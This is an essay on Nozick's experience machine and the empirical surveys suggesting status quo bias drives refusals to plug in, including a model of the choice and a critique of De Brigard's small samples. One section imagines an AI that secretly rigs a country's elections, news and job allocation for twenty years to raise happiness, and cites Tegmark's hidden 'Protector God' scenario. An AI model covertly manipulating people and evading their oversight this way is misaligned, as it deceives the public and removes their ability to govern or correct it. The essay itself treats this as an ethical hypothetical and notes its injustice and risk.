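# The experience machine, its empirical critics, and pleasant lives steered by a hidden AI

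## Nozick's experience machine and the case of a hidden AI

The experience machine is a thought experiment about what makes a person's life go well. The question is whether anyone should give up ordinary life for an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they want while they believe those experiences are real. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the device in *The Experience Machine*, a few pages of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and returned to it in *The Examined Life* (1989). Most people who hear the description refuse. For decades philosophers took that refusal as a near-conclusive argument that pleasure is not all that matters in a life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks routinely called the pleasure-only view false because of this argument.

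That confidence has weakened since about 2010. Researchers varied the choice in surveys, for instance by telling respondents that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave, and many chose to stay. Some of the original refusal may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has. Critics of the surveys reply that a preference for reality remains even without that attachment.

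It matters for artificial intelligence how much of Nozick's argument withstands the empirical criticism. We can imagine an unnoticed AI that shapes much of what happens to people and leaves them happier than before. It is hard to say whether those people have lost anything without first deciding whether a life can be worse than it feels.

### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

In the 1974 version, "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached. She doesn't know she is in the tank, and she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel, making a friend, or reading an interesting book. She plugs in for life but programs it about two years at a time, choosing from a large library of experiences that businesses have compiled by studying other people's lives. After each period, she spends ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank and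 chooses her experiences for the next two years.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the 1974 subject plugs in for two years, but the original text reads "for life", and two years is the time between programming sessions. When the philosopher Dan Weijers gave survey respondents the 1974 version, 9% of those who refused gave a reason along the lines that coming out every two years would be depressing. That is a reasonable worry about how pleasant the life would be, but it has nothing to do with whether reality matters.

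The 1989 version avoids the problem because a person chooses once, for the rest of their life. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. A person who enters forgets having chosen to, so the knowledge that a pleasure is artificial never spoils it. Anyone who would find a fully scripted life dull can switch on a random device.

Most of these details remove an irrelevant reason for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. Nozick tells readers to ignore who would service the machines if everyone were in a tank, and he thinks asking whether the technology is feasible misses the point. Later retellings, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, add that the machine will not break down. A few moments of distress before plugging in should count for little against a lifetime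 of bliss. Nozick also sets aside whether one can know that one is not already in such a machine and whether the experiences in it make up a real world of their own, two questions that philosophy students tend to raise immediately.

Nozick's question is narrower than many readers assume. In 1989 he wrote that the issue is whether plugging in "would constitute the very best life, or tie for being best". He had no objection to a short visit, which might be instructive or fun, and he was not asking whether the machine is better than a life of torture. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (2016), the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins points out that discussions often miss this and treat the example as an attempt to show that machine life is terrible. She thinks Nozick is partly to blame for the misreading, since torture is the only worse life he mentions. Someone can deny that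 the machine offers the best possible life and still rank it above many real ones.

### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick gave three reasons in 1974. People want to do certain things, and not merely to have the experience of doing them. In some cases they want the experience only because they wanted to do the thing in the first place: the would-be novelist wants to write the novel, and the feeling of writing it would hold little appeal otherwise. (He asks in a parenthesis why people want this, and leaves the question there.)

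People also want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick argues that someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. He thinks there is no fact about that person's character, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".

His remaining reason is that the machine limits people to a man-made reality, no deeper than what other people can construct, when many want to stay open to contact with something deeper. He compares this to the dispute over psychoactive drugs, which some people see as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality. This is the easiest of the three reasons to dismiss, because a reader who doubts that a deeper reality exists won't think the machine cuts people off from one. By 1989 he was emphasizing something more ordinary, "an actual connection with reality". This is usually called contact with reality,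 meaning true beliefs, real relationships and real effects on the world, rather than only the experience of them.

Nozick tries to remove each reason for refusing the experience machine by imagining further machines. The first, a transformation machine, answers the worry about character by turning people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, so long as they remain themselves. But surely, he says, nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank. So perhaps people also want to make a difference to the world. He then imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced and adds the user's contribution to any joint effort.

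The result machine is a strange addition because it involves no illusion about outcomes. If its user would have built a hospital, the machine produces a real hospital that treats patients, but the user has not built it. Nozick says that what disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that people may want to live their own lives, with "live" as an active verb, in contact with reality, but he does not develop the thought. He ends the passage by arguing that nobody can claim an animal's feelings are the only limit on what humans may do to it until someone has worked out what matters to people besides experience and shown that it does not also matter for animals.

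In the 1989 text, Nozick gives an argument that doesn't need the machine. He writes that few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfactions that rested on deceptions the child never detected. He imagines an artist whose critics and friends pretend to admire his work but snicker behind his back, whose apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and whose apparently loving children detest him. The man is happy, but he takes pleasure in the admiration, fidelity and love because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real.

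Hawkins collects several similar cases from other philosophers. L. W. Sumner described a person in a happy relationship with a partner who is secretly unfaithful, and T. M. Scanlon described a man whose supposed friends despise him. The person in the tank is wrong about everything, but these people are wrong about only one or two things that matter a great deal to them, which could happen to anyone.

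The person in the tank is alone in her illusion, so in 1989 Nozick imagines a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, with each person getting a matching piece of it. He thinks this might be less objectionable, but still objectionable. He says people also want their free choices to be real, and that the appearance of choosing would not satisfy them.

Nozick claims that connection to reality is valuable whether or not anyone desires it, and that happiness is "only a small part of the interesting story". But as Hawkins notes, he does not work out how much value the connection has or how bad it is to lack it. This omission hardly affects the claim that the machine does not offer the best life, since any value above zero could be enough, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to weigh contact with reality against a large gain in happiness.

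### The theories under attack, and a bias

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a good quality but is not good *for* the painting. Hedonism about well-being is the claim that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. In the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is.

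Mental-state theories hold that only how life feels from the inside affects well-being. On such a theory, winning a Nobel Prize can improve a life, but only through the winner's experiences, so a person who falsely believed she had won, and never found out, would benefit just as much.

Hedonism is the best-known mental-state theory but not the only one. Older objections to hedonism often concerned which experiences are worth having. Hawkins cites James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness put up with torment because painkillers dulled his thinking. If that was a sensible choice for his own good, then pleasure and pain are not all that matters to well-being. But clear thought is also a mental state, so the example does not refute other mental-state theories. The experience machine threatens them all, because it could supply clear thinking as easily as pleasure.

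The survey researchers challenge the argument mainly by appealing to status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is how things already are. Bostrom and Ord illustrate this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006) with an experiment in which students randomly received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate and could then swap. If the students had kept whichever they liked better, about half should have wanted to trade, but roughly 90% kept what they had.

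The word "unjustified" matters in that definition because, as Bostrom and Ord concede, the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them was no mistake. They think fondness is less likely to explain the results of a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred the arrangement they had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers were getting. Among those other customers, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable supply, and 5.8% wanted the reliable one.

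Everyone who answers Nozick's question is, as far as they know, already living in the real world. Refusing the machine might therefore express a judgement that reality matters, or it might reflect a preference for what one already has, as with the mug.

### A country that an AI steers

Suppose that for twenty years an AI has chosen which news spreads in a country, which candidates win its elections, and which jobs and introductions reach which people. Nobody suspects this. Everything else is what it appears to be. People marry other people, raise real children, and do real work, and the courts and schools are real and staffed by humans. Average life satisfaction has risen over the twenty years from 6.5 to 8 out of 10.

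That is a very large gain. Finland, which leads the ranking in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) for the ninth year running, averages 7.764, so the steered country would rank first. Life satisfaction is a rating that people give their lives, which is not quite the same as pleasure, and someone could report an 8 and still have rather flat days. To give hedonism its best chance, we can assume that the days feel better too. Even with an average of 8, some people could lose out, such as a candidate who would have won without the AI's interference.

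A life among real people and things can be called a steered life if an AI shapes its course without anyone knowing. The idea has a precedent in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), which summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Protector God", an almost all-powerful AI maximises human happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people approve. The steered country is closer to "Protector God", but its AI is less powerful and more completely hidden.

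Nozick's thought experiment is relevant to the steered country even though its residents, unlike the person in the tank, have real spouses and real jobs. The residents are not suffering, do not feel manipulated, and are more satisfied than they used to be. If any mental-state theory is true, and their experiences have improved by its standard, then their lives have improved and there is nothing to set against the gain. A critic who says the steering has harmed them in some way therefore has to hold that a thing can be bad for people without ever showing up in their experience. Nozick designed the machine to test that claim, and no other test of it has drawn so much argument or so many surveys.

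A hedonist can also condemn the AI as unjust and risky. Rigging an election wrongs the voters even if every one of them ends up better off, and a hidden ruler that has been kind for twenty years might not stay kind. It is harder to say whether the residents' lives are worse for them than they seem, supposing that the AI never turns against them and they never find out. If some preference for reality remains once the surveys are taken into account, it is also unclear whether that preference is strong enough to count against the move from 6.5 to 8, when so much of what these people care about is already real.

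## What a refusal to plug in can and cannot prove

When someone refuses the experience machine, we learn something about what that person wants, but hedonism is a claim about what is good for people. To argue against hedonism from these refusals, philosophers need a premise that connects what people want to what is good for them, and they have tried to supply one in two ways.

### Two versions of the argument

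Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, lays out both versions as numbered premises, following earlier work by Dan Weijers and Vanessa Schouten. In the deductive version, the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Going by how it feels from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. Even setting aside their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
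3. If they do, then reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. Whatever matters for its own sake to the vast majority of reasonable people is good for a person in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing except pleasure is good for a person in itself.

Premises 2 to 4 imply that reality is in itself good for a person, which contradicts hedonism. The argument is valid, but premise 4 is doubtful because it moves from what people value to what is valuable, and people can value the wrong things. Buscicchi's example is wealth: most people value it, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. The example is slightly weak, because most people want money for what it buys, and premise 4 is about things people want for their own sake.

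Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) gives a better example. In it, tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. Smoking brings no pleasure and serves no further purpose, but people want to smoke just for the sake of smoking, so badly that they turn down a proven cure. It is hard to believe that smoking therefore makes their lives go well.

Silverstein also explains why premise 4 is easy to overlook. People who say it matters whether it rains today usually mean only that their hopes depend on the weather, while someone who says philosophy is all that matters in life may mean that a life without it goes badly. Nozick asks what "matters to us", and a reader can move from the weaker meaning to the stronger one without noticing.

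Nozick did not intend the deductive argument, though. Ben Bramble (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine* that Nozick thought the importance of connection to reality "is why we desire it". On that view, the value explains the desire, which is close to the other version of the argument.

The other version keeps premises 1, 2 and 5 but replaces premises 3 and 4 with two claims about explanation. The best explanation of the refusals is that reality matters to people for its own sake. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false, though this is not certain. We often reason this way. If nearly everyone who tastes a soup calls it salty, it probably is salty, unless the cook told them beforehand that he had spilled the salt.

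This more modest argument is the one worth discussing. Lin (2016) similarly argues in *How To Use the Experience Machine* that the machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in slides for a talk, accept that people can care about the wrong things but add that ethics has to use intuitions about value at some stage. They call the judgement of most reasonable people "an arbitrary but useful standard". Hedonists can hardly object to that standard, because they also rely on nearly everyone finding it obvious that pleasure is good.

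The argument infers that people who refuse to plug in care about reality for its own sake, and that they care because reality is valuable. Either inference fails if there is a better explanation. People might refuse because they fear the machine will break down, worry about their families, or want to keep the life they know. Even if they do care about reality for its own sake, something other than its value might explain why.

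Bramble thinks that explanations of why people refuse to plug in miss the point. On his reading, Nozick's question is only meant to prompt the intuition that plugging in would not be best for a person. We could instead ask directly whether living in a machine that never fails would be best for a stranger, and Bramble says that most people still answer no. He gives no figures, and he acknowledges that fear or bias could distort the intuition as well as the choice.

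The refusals may also express a considered judgement about something other than well-being. Silverstein points out that a life in the tank might be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, while still going well for the person living it. James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better for him, not because it would be nobler or more beautiful. But he offered no argument for this, and it isn't clear that introspection can separate these judgements so neatly. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, also doubts that the different versions of the machine elicit intuitions about what is good for a person.

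### Could pleasure explain the refusals?

Silverstein's main proposal is that people dislike the machine because of the way pleasure has shaped their desires (he prefers the word "happiness", but he means a kind of experience). He starts from a theory of how desires form, from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. On this theory, a desire gets stronger when acting on it makes someone happy and weaker when acting on it makes them unhappy. People come to want things for their own sake because those things used to bring them happiness. Someone might take up philosophy because it is fun and still want to do it after it stops being fun, although enough misery would eventually wear the desire away.

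Silverstein also cites Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it. Experience therefore strengthens the desires for friendship and knowledge and weakens the desire to pursue happiness directly. It also strengthens the desire for contact with reality, because people repeatedly find that being deceived leads to suffering. They still recoil from Nozick's machine, even though being deceived there never leads to suffering. Silverstein thinks this reaction is a sign that their intuitions are working properly for a world without such machines.

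Buscicchi replies that Silverstein's argument requires psychological hedonism, the theory that people are only ever motivated by pleasure. The refusals look like a counterexample to that theory, because most people pick the option with less pleasure. A defender would have to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure drives the refusals, and nobody has shown that such a desire exists. But this reply doesn't fully answer Silverstein, who allows that people want things other than happiness for their own sake. His claim is about where those desires came from, and a desire with that origin can easily lead someone to give up pleasure.

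Bramble asks two harder questions, namely how a person's own desire for contact with reality turns into a feeling that such contact is good for people in general, and which intuitions about well-being we can still trust. If an intuition is suspect because conditioning produced it, we need some reason to exempt the intuition that pleasure is good, and Bramble finds Silverstein's case for the exemption underdeveloped. He puts the same questions to Roger Crisp, who suggested that valuing honesty and accomplishment helped early humans to survive. Bramble adds that he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for someone, yet doubts that he has any basic desire for contact with reality. That is only one philosopher's report about his own mind, and the question about exemptions seems the more serious problem.

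Silverstein also wants a stronger conclusion. He says that all our desires trace back to happiness, and that only hedonism can explain this. This seems wrong, because the theory of conditioning already explains the link. Happiness reinforces desires, and it would do so whether it was the only good thing in life or one of several. He also warns against trusting intuitions about situations as unusual as the experience machine, yet he himself relies on an imagined world of joyless, incurable smokers.

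Hewitt (2010), in *What Do Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine Really Tell Us about Hedonism?*, makes a suggestion that is easier to test. People might have pleasure-based reasons to avoid the machine, such as the risk of something going wrong, and telling them to ignore those reasons may not work. Hewitt recommends filling in the concrete details that would make the reasons irrelevant, and thinks our feelings about the machine might then become less negative. She also argues that a hedonist may have good reason to treat other things as valuable in themselves, because in the actual world that may be the best way to get pleasure. If so, we should expect anti-hedonist intuitions even if hedonism is true, and they are weaker evidence against it than they seemed.

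Buscicchi accepts a weak version of all this, that the pursuit of pleasure partly explains the refusals. The thought of plugging in is unpleasant, and Nozick's instruction to disregard a few moments of distress may not help much, since many people avoid the dentist because of a few moments of distress. Buscicchi also cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and colleagues, who found that people's choices in everyday ethical situations and their answers to mathematics problems correlated with how pleasant they had found the options. But the mathematics result suggests that people's judgments could be influencing their pleasure, since they presumably enjoy a solution more when they think it is correct. As Buscicchi says, there is no specific evidence that the pursuit of pleasure plays a large role in responses to the machine.

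### The reversal test

Status quo bias is a more promising rival explanation. The bias is hard to tell apart from a sensible preference for staying put, and Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to distinguish the two. Their main example is a safe and affordable method of raising human intelligence.

If someone thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask what they think of lowering it. Most people who oppose the increase will also oppose the decrease, which commits them to saying that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. But a quantity that can take a wide range of values has few local optima, and it would be quite a coincidence if we were at one. So they owe an explanation of why the current level is so good. If they have none, we have reason to suspect status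 quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of explanation that might do the job:

- Evolution may have already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than it gains. The metric system is better than American units, but it doesn't follow that the United States should switch.
- The potential losses may be much larger than the potential gains.
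- The change may benefit only new or radically altered people, and some moral theories give us no reason to create such people.

They argue that none of these succeeds for intelligence, but they don't think the test always favours change. If someone proposed making everybody four inches taller, the cost of new clothes, buildings and vehicles might be reason enough to leave height alone.

Their second test, the Double Reversal Test, deals with costs and risks more directly. Imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were to begin with. Surely they should not pour in more poison to prevent this. If so, the higher level of intelligence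 is worth having, all things considered, and there is a strong case for raising intelligence even if no poison ever gets into the water.

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, applies the idea to Nozick with a case called the Trip to Reality. You are away at a conference when someone tells you that you are in an experience machine. You take a pill that brings you out, and find that reality is a little duller than the life you know. Nearly all your friends and family are either in machines themselves or don't exist. Your father is there, but he isn't really the man you know as Dad. You can stay, or take another pill that returns you to the machine and wipes your memory of the trip. Weijers says that dramatically more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's version, and he cites small surveys by Felipe De Brigard that point the same way. He concludes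 that status quo bias best explains the original refusals, and that any missing parts of the explanation are unimportant. (He doesn't think this saves hedonism, which has other objections to answer.)

Weijers calls this comparison a reversal test, but it differs from the one Bostrom and Ord describe. Their test keeps the starting point fixed and reverses the direction of the change, whereas the Trip to Reality changes the starting point. Their appeal to coincidence doesn't apply either, because one of two options must be at least as good as the other, and already having the better one isn't suspicious. A test closer to theirs would treat contact with reality as a matter of degree. We could ask people who won't trade any of it for more pleasure whether they would give up some pleasure to get more of it, say by finding out what their friends really think of them.

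The Trip to Reality is still useful, since the starting point shouldn't matter to someone who is only comparing pleasure with reality. But an attachment to one's present life need not be a mistake. Weijers suggests that people might return to the machine because they reasonably prefer their relationships there, and says this would be great news for hedonists. It would show that people can have reasons to choose an unreal life. But a strict hedonist has no reason to prefer these friends to equally enjoyable new ones, so a person who goes back for their sake seems to care about something other than pleasure.

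### A model of the choice

It helps to put numbers on this. Let *p* be the extra pleasure that the machine offers, *r* the weight that a person gives to living in reality, and *s* the pull of whatever situation they are already in, whether or not the pull is rational. Assume for simplicity that these add up. Then:

- Someone who starts in reality refuses the machine if *r* + *s* > *p*.
- Someone who starts in the machine stays there if *p* + *s* > *r*.

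Here is what a few different people would do:

| Person | *p* | *r* | *s* | Starting in reality | Starting in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values reality a lot | 10 | 8 | 4 | refuses (12 > 10) | stays (14 > 8) |
| Pure hedonist | 10 | 0 | 4 | plugs in (4 < 10) | stays (14 > 0) |
| Pure hedonist with a very strong pull | 10 | 0 | 12 | refuses (12 > 10) | stays (22 > 0) |
| Values reality above the extra pleasure | 10 | 15 | 4 | refuses (19 > 10) | leaves (14 < 15) |
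| Values reality a lot, equal pleasure | 0 | 8 | 4 | refuses (12 > 0) | leaves (4 < 8) |
| Values reality a little, equal pleasure | 0 | 3 | 4 | refuses (7 > 0) | stays (4 > 3) |

The person in the top row values reality a lot and still chooses the machine when they start inside it. In general, a person sticks with their starting point in both versions when *s* is larger than the gap between *p* and *r*. With *p* at 10 and *s* at 4, this happens for any *r* between 6 and 14. So if the pull of the present is moderate, the people whose answers flip care about reality quite a lot.

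A pure hedonist gives both answers only if *s* exceeds *p*, so that the pull of the familiar outweighs all of the extra pleasure. This may be less extreme than it sounds, even when the machine offers a lifetime of bliss. Weijers cites research suggesting that people value a prospective gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. A hedonist who counted all the pleasures of their present life as a loss, and weighed them double, would refuse any machine that didn't more than double their pleasure.

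Doubts about the machine could also shrink *p*. Weijers suggests that we unconsciously compare it with the computers we know, which crash, even though Nozick rules this out. If a pure hedonist expects 3 extra units of pleasure from the machine instead of 10, a status quo bias *s* of 4 is enough to make them refuse. A hedonist who starts inside the machine has no such doubts, because as far as they know their life has never crashed. Disbelief and status quo bias could therefore together produce a refusal that neither would produce alone.

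When people's answers change with the starting point, *s* must be influencing them, and a refusal from outside the machine doesn't prove that a person values reality more than the pleasure on offer. This seriously weakens any argument that took the refusals at face value. But it doesn't show that *r* is zero, as it must be for a pure hedonist. Weijers may be right that people's attachment to their present situation decides the outcome, but in the top row, the part of the explanation he calls unimportant is an *r* of 8.

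Some other answers are more informative. A person who leaves the machine for a less pleasant reality must have an *r* greater than *p* + *s*, which is strong evidence that they value reality. A person who plugs in from the outside must have an *r* smaller than *p*, though it could still be well above zero. If the two lives are equally pleasant and the person starts inside, they will leave only if *r* exceeds *s*, so staying shows only that *r* is no greater than *s*.

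The model is crude. The pull might be stronger in one direction than in the other. If a survey gives the two versions to different groups, we see only two percentages and have to guess how many people would have changed their answer. And *r* covers every reason to prefer reality, including moral and aesthetic ones, so a positive *r* isn't direct evidence about well-being.

### Valuing reality, but valuing pleasure more

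A person with an *r* of 8 would take the machine's 10 units of pleasure if nothing held them to their present life, but would still regard leaving reality as a loss. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, calls this kind of view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. On this view, living in reality is good for us in itself, as other things besides pleasure may be, but pleasure counts for more, so a very pleasant life in the machine is better for a person than a far less pleasant real one.

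Rowland asks us to imagine someone whose real life is lonely, full of pain and without achievement, and whose only way out is an experience machine. We can think this person would be better off plugging in and still think reality has some value. Rowland argues that many people hold such a view, because De Brigard's respondents were much keener to stay in the machine when the alternative was a prison than when it was a millionaire's life in Monaco. This pattern is also consistent with hedonism, since prison is less pleasant than Monaco. Rowland argues more convincingly that starting people inside the machine doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias then favours the machine.

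Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism leaves open how many units of pleasure reality is worth (*r*). Someone with an *r* of 1 and someone with an *r* of 9 both hold a version of it, and if nothing else affects their choice, both would give up reality for 10 units of pleasure. If the machine offered only 5, the person with an *r* of 9 would refuse. Rowland tried to isolate the value of reality by making the two lives equally pleasant, and over 90% of respondents favoured the real one. But when choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, someone with an *r* of 1 makes the same choice as someone with an *r* of 9. This is one way of putting what critics call the freebie problem.

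## Surveys that start people inside the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber, then an undergraduate, reversed Nozick's question in *Mental Statism and the Experience Machine*, asking readers whether they would leave an experience machine if they were already connected to one. He agreed that most people would refuse to plug in, but thought many would also refuse to unplug. If he was right, anyone who uses refusals to plug in as evidence against hedonism has to explain why we should trust people who start outside the machine more than people who start inside it. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested the same reversal in a 2001 conference paper.

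Buscicchi explains that the reversal works as a test because both questions are supposed to involve roughly the same trade-off between pleasure and reality, so the starting point shouldn't change the answer.

### De Brigard's survey

Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, put a version of this question to undergraduates in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). Each student read a story in which a man named Mr. Smith comes to their door and tells them that someone plugged their brain into an experience machine by mistake, meaning to connect somebody else. Everything they have ever experienced came from a computer program designed to give them pleasure. Even the unpleasant parts, like the long wait for concert tickets, were there to prepare them for greater pleasures. They can stay connected and have their memory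 of the conversation removed, or they can go back to their real life.

(The name and the outfit recall Agent Smith, the villain of *The Matrix*. This is a little unfortunate, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the film brings in worries that have nothing to do with well-being. The machines in it have enslaved humanity.)

The plain version gives no details of your real life. Another version adds that in reality you are a prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and another that you are a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 24 students answered each version. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality in the plain version, 13% in the prison version and 50% in the Monaco version.

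Oddly, Monaco attracted slightly fewer people than a reality they knew nothing about. Students who read the plain version may have pictured a real life much like the one they had. De Brigard then ran another experiment on the plain version, adding a sentence that warned some respondents that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far" (quoted in Ross 2022, *A Response to The Experience Machine*). Of those who read the warning, 59% stayed in the machine.

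| What respondents learned about real life | Stayed | Left | 95% confidence interval for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in West Virginia | 87% | 13% (3 of 24) | 4% to 31% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% (12 of 24) | 31% to 69% |
| Nothing | 46% | 54% (13 of 24) | 35% to 72% |
| Not at all like the present life | 59% | 41% | about 24% to 61% |

The last column gives intervals because 24 answers are not many. If De Brigard had asked thousands of similar students, the share choosing Monaco could easily have been a third or two thirds. The interval in the bottom row assumes another group of 24, but 14 people out of 24 would be 58%, not 59%, so the group was probably a slightly different size or there is a small rounding error.

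The difference between the prison and Monaco versions is probably real. If the two descriptions made no difference to people's choices, a gap that large would appear in only about one survey in ninety. The other differences are much less certain. The puzzling gap between Monaco and the plain version amounts to one student. The warning that life outside would be different reduced the share leaving by 13 percentage points, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. De Brigard would have needed about 230 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 13 points.

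Accounts also differ on who the students were. The Chronicle describes them as undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, while Buscicchi calls them philosophy students. The difference matters a bit because anyone who had already read an ethics textbook would have known which answer philosophers expect.

### Attachment to the life one knows

De Brigard argues that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been experiencing, whether it is real or virtual. He draws on the economists' idea that the disadvantages of leaving one's current situation "loom larger than the advantages". On his account, the students who stayed in the machine did so for the same reason that other people refuse to enter it. He concludes that we shouldn't take the refusals as evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

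The Monaco version is his best evidence. Leaving would have given the students both reality and a great deal of money, yet half chose to stay. Anyone who cared about reality had a reason to leave, and so did anyone who cared only about pleasure and expected to enjoy being rich. A careful hedonist might have expected Monaco to be less pleasant, since new wealth tends to make people happier only until they get used to it, and the life they already had came from a program designed to please them. But it's hard to believe that half of a group of undergraduates reasoned this way. Some attachment to their present lives seems a much more natural explanation.

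That attachment may be justified, so it is not necessarily a *bias*. Mr. Smith's offer also gives people a sensible reason to stay that is missing from Nozick's question. People who stay forget the conversation and carry on as before, but those who leave remember the whole life they have lost and presumably grieve for it. People who enter Nozick's 1989 machine, by contrast, forget their choice. Even a hedonist with no status quo bias would count the grief as a reason to stay in De Brigard's machine.

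De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, names risk aversion alongside status quo bias. The two are easy to confuse because both favour staying put. But someone who dislikes gambling with their happiness might turn down an unknown life without favouring their current life just because it is theirs. Risk aversion could explain why people stay in the plain version, where the outside might be anything. It is a weaker explanation in the Monaco version, where people at least know that they will be rich.

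He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world where people socialise and build things through characters they control, and where some users find meaning and fulfilment. This is a weak parallel to the experience machine, because Second Life users know they are at a computer and the friends they make there are other people, so they are still largely in contact with reality. The example is good evidence that valuable parts of a life can take place in a virtual setting, but it doesn't help much in judging the life of someone who doesn't know that all their friends are fake.

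The chapter's title also makes a stronger claim than the 2010 results support. In every version except the prison one, at least four in ten students chose reality.

### The comparison De Brigard didn't make

De Brigard didn't give Nozick's original question to a comparable group of students, so his surveys can't show how much the starting point matters. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, offers the nearest substitute. When he tested the original question, 66 of 79 people (84%) preferred reality, compared with 3 of 24 in De Brigard's prison version. Weijers calls the difference large but says it is impossible to know how much of it comes from differences between the groups and the experimental conditions.

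De Brigard's prison version is also a strange comparison to Nozick's question, since Nozick offers people a blissful life in place of an ordinary one and De Brigard offers them a miserable one. People can consistently refuse both offers because, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, they can value reality without valuing it enough to go to prison.

Buscicchi nevertheless regards the prison version as the true reversal, because leaving the machine there clearly means giving up a lot of pleasure. He doesn't think it matters that this machine spares people misery instead of offering them bliss. His evidence is a survey by Hindriks and Douven (2018), in which 29% of people said they would enter an ordinary experience machine and 26% said they would enter one to avoid a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences.

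Taken at face value, the 26% figure means that about three quarters of people would accept a thoroughly unpleasant future rather than plug in. This is a better comparison for De Brigard's result than Nozick's original case, because real life is miserable in both surveys. Of people who start outside the machine, 74% choose the miserable reality, compared with 13% of those who start inside. The gap is so large that the starting point probably explains some of it. But the surveys used different people and different wording, and an unpleasant future in your own home is not the same as a prison cell in West Virginia.

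The plain version leads to a more modest estimate. In Weijers's test of Nozick's original, 84% chose reality, compared with 54% in De Brigard's plain version. If people feel some pull towards wherever they start, as in the earlier model, and nothing else differs between the two questions, then 54% would choose reality from either side, 16% would choose the machine from either side, and the starting point would decide the choice of the remaining 30%. Without the pull, between 54% and 84% would choose reality.

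On those assumptions, a majority would prefer reality even without status quo bias, so the result does little damage to Nozick's argument. But the calculation is fragile. The 54% represents only 13 students, and its confidence interval goes down to 35%. The calculation also assumes that the two questions offer the same extra pleasure, and it isn't clear how much pleasure De Brigard's students thought they would be giving up.

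### What people imagine outside

Carlsmith has a good objection here. Mr. Smith tells people that their lives so far have been optimised for pleasure, but those lives include stale toast, tax forms and back pain. If this is the pleasant version, then without other information it seems reasonable to infer that reality is pretty bad.

If respondents make this inference, the plain version isn't neutral. It offers them a choice between their present life and one they have been given reason to think is worse, so they could choose to stay and still value reality a fair amount. De Brigard tried to account for the unpleasant parts of life by having Mr. Smith explain that they lead to greater pleasures. This might help with the concert queue, but it makes Carlsmith's problem worse, because a reader who believes the explanation now thinks that even their bad days served a purpose and that bad days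 outside the machine would not.

The same inference could explain why more people stayed after reading the added warning. If a program has been maximising your pleasure and you learn that life outside is not at all like this one, you would probably infer that nobody is maximising your pleasure out there. Someone who cared about both reality and pleasure would then be less keen to leave, even without any status quo bias. So even if the warning did lead more people to stay, that doesn't show that they stayed out of attachment to the familiar.

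The Monaco version best resists the objection because respondents have at least been promised an enviable life. This is another reason to give it more weight than the prison or plain version when judging De Brigard's explanation. Unfortunately, much of the case for that explanation then rests on 12 students.

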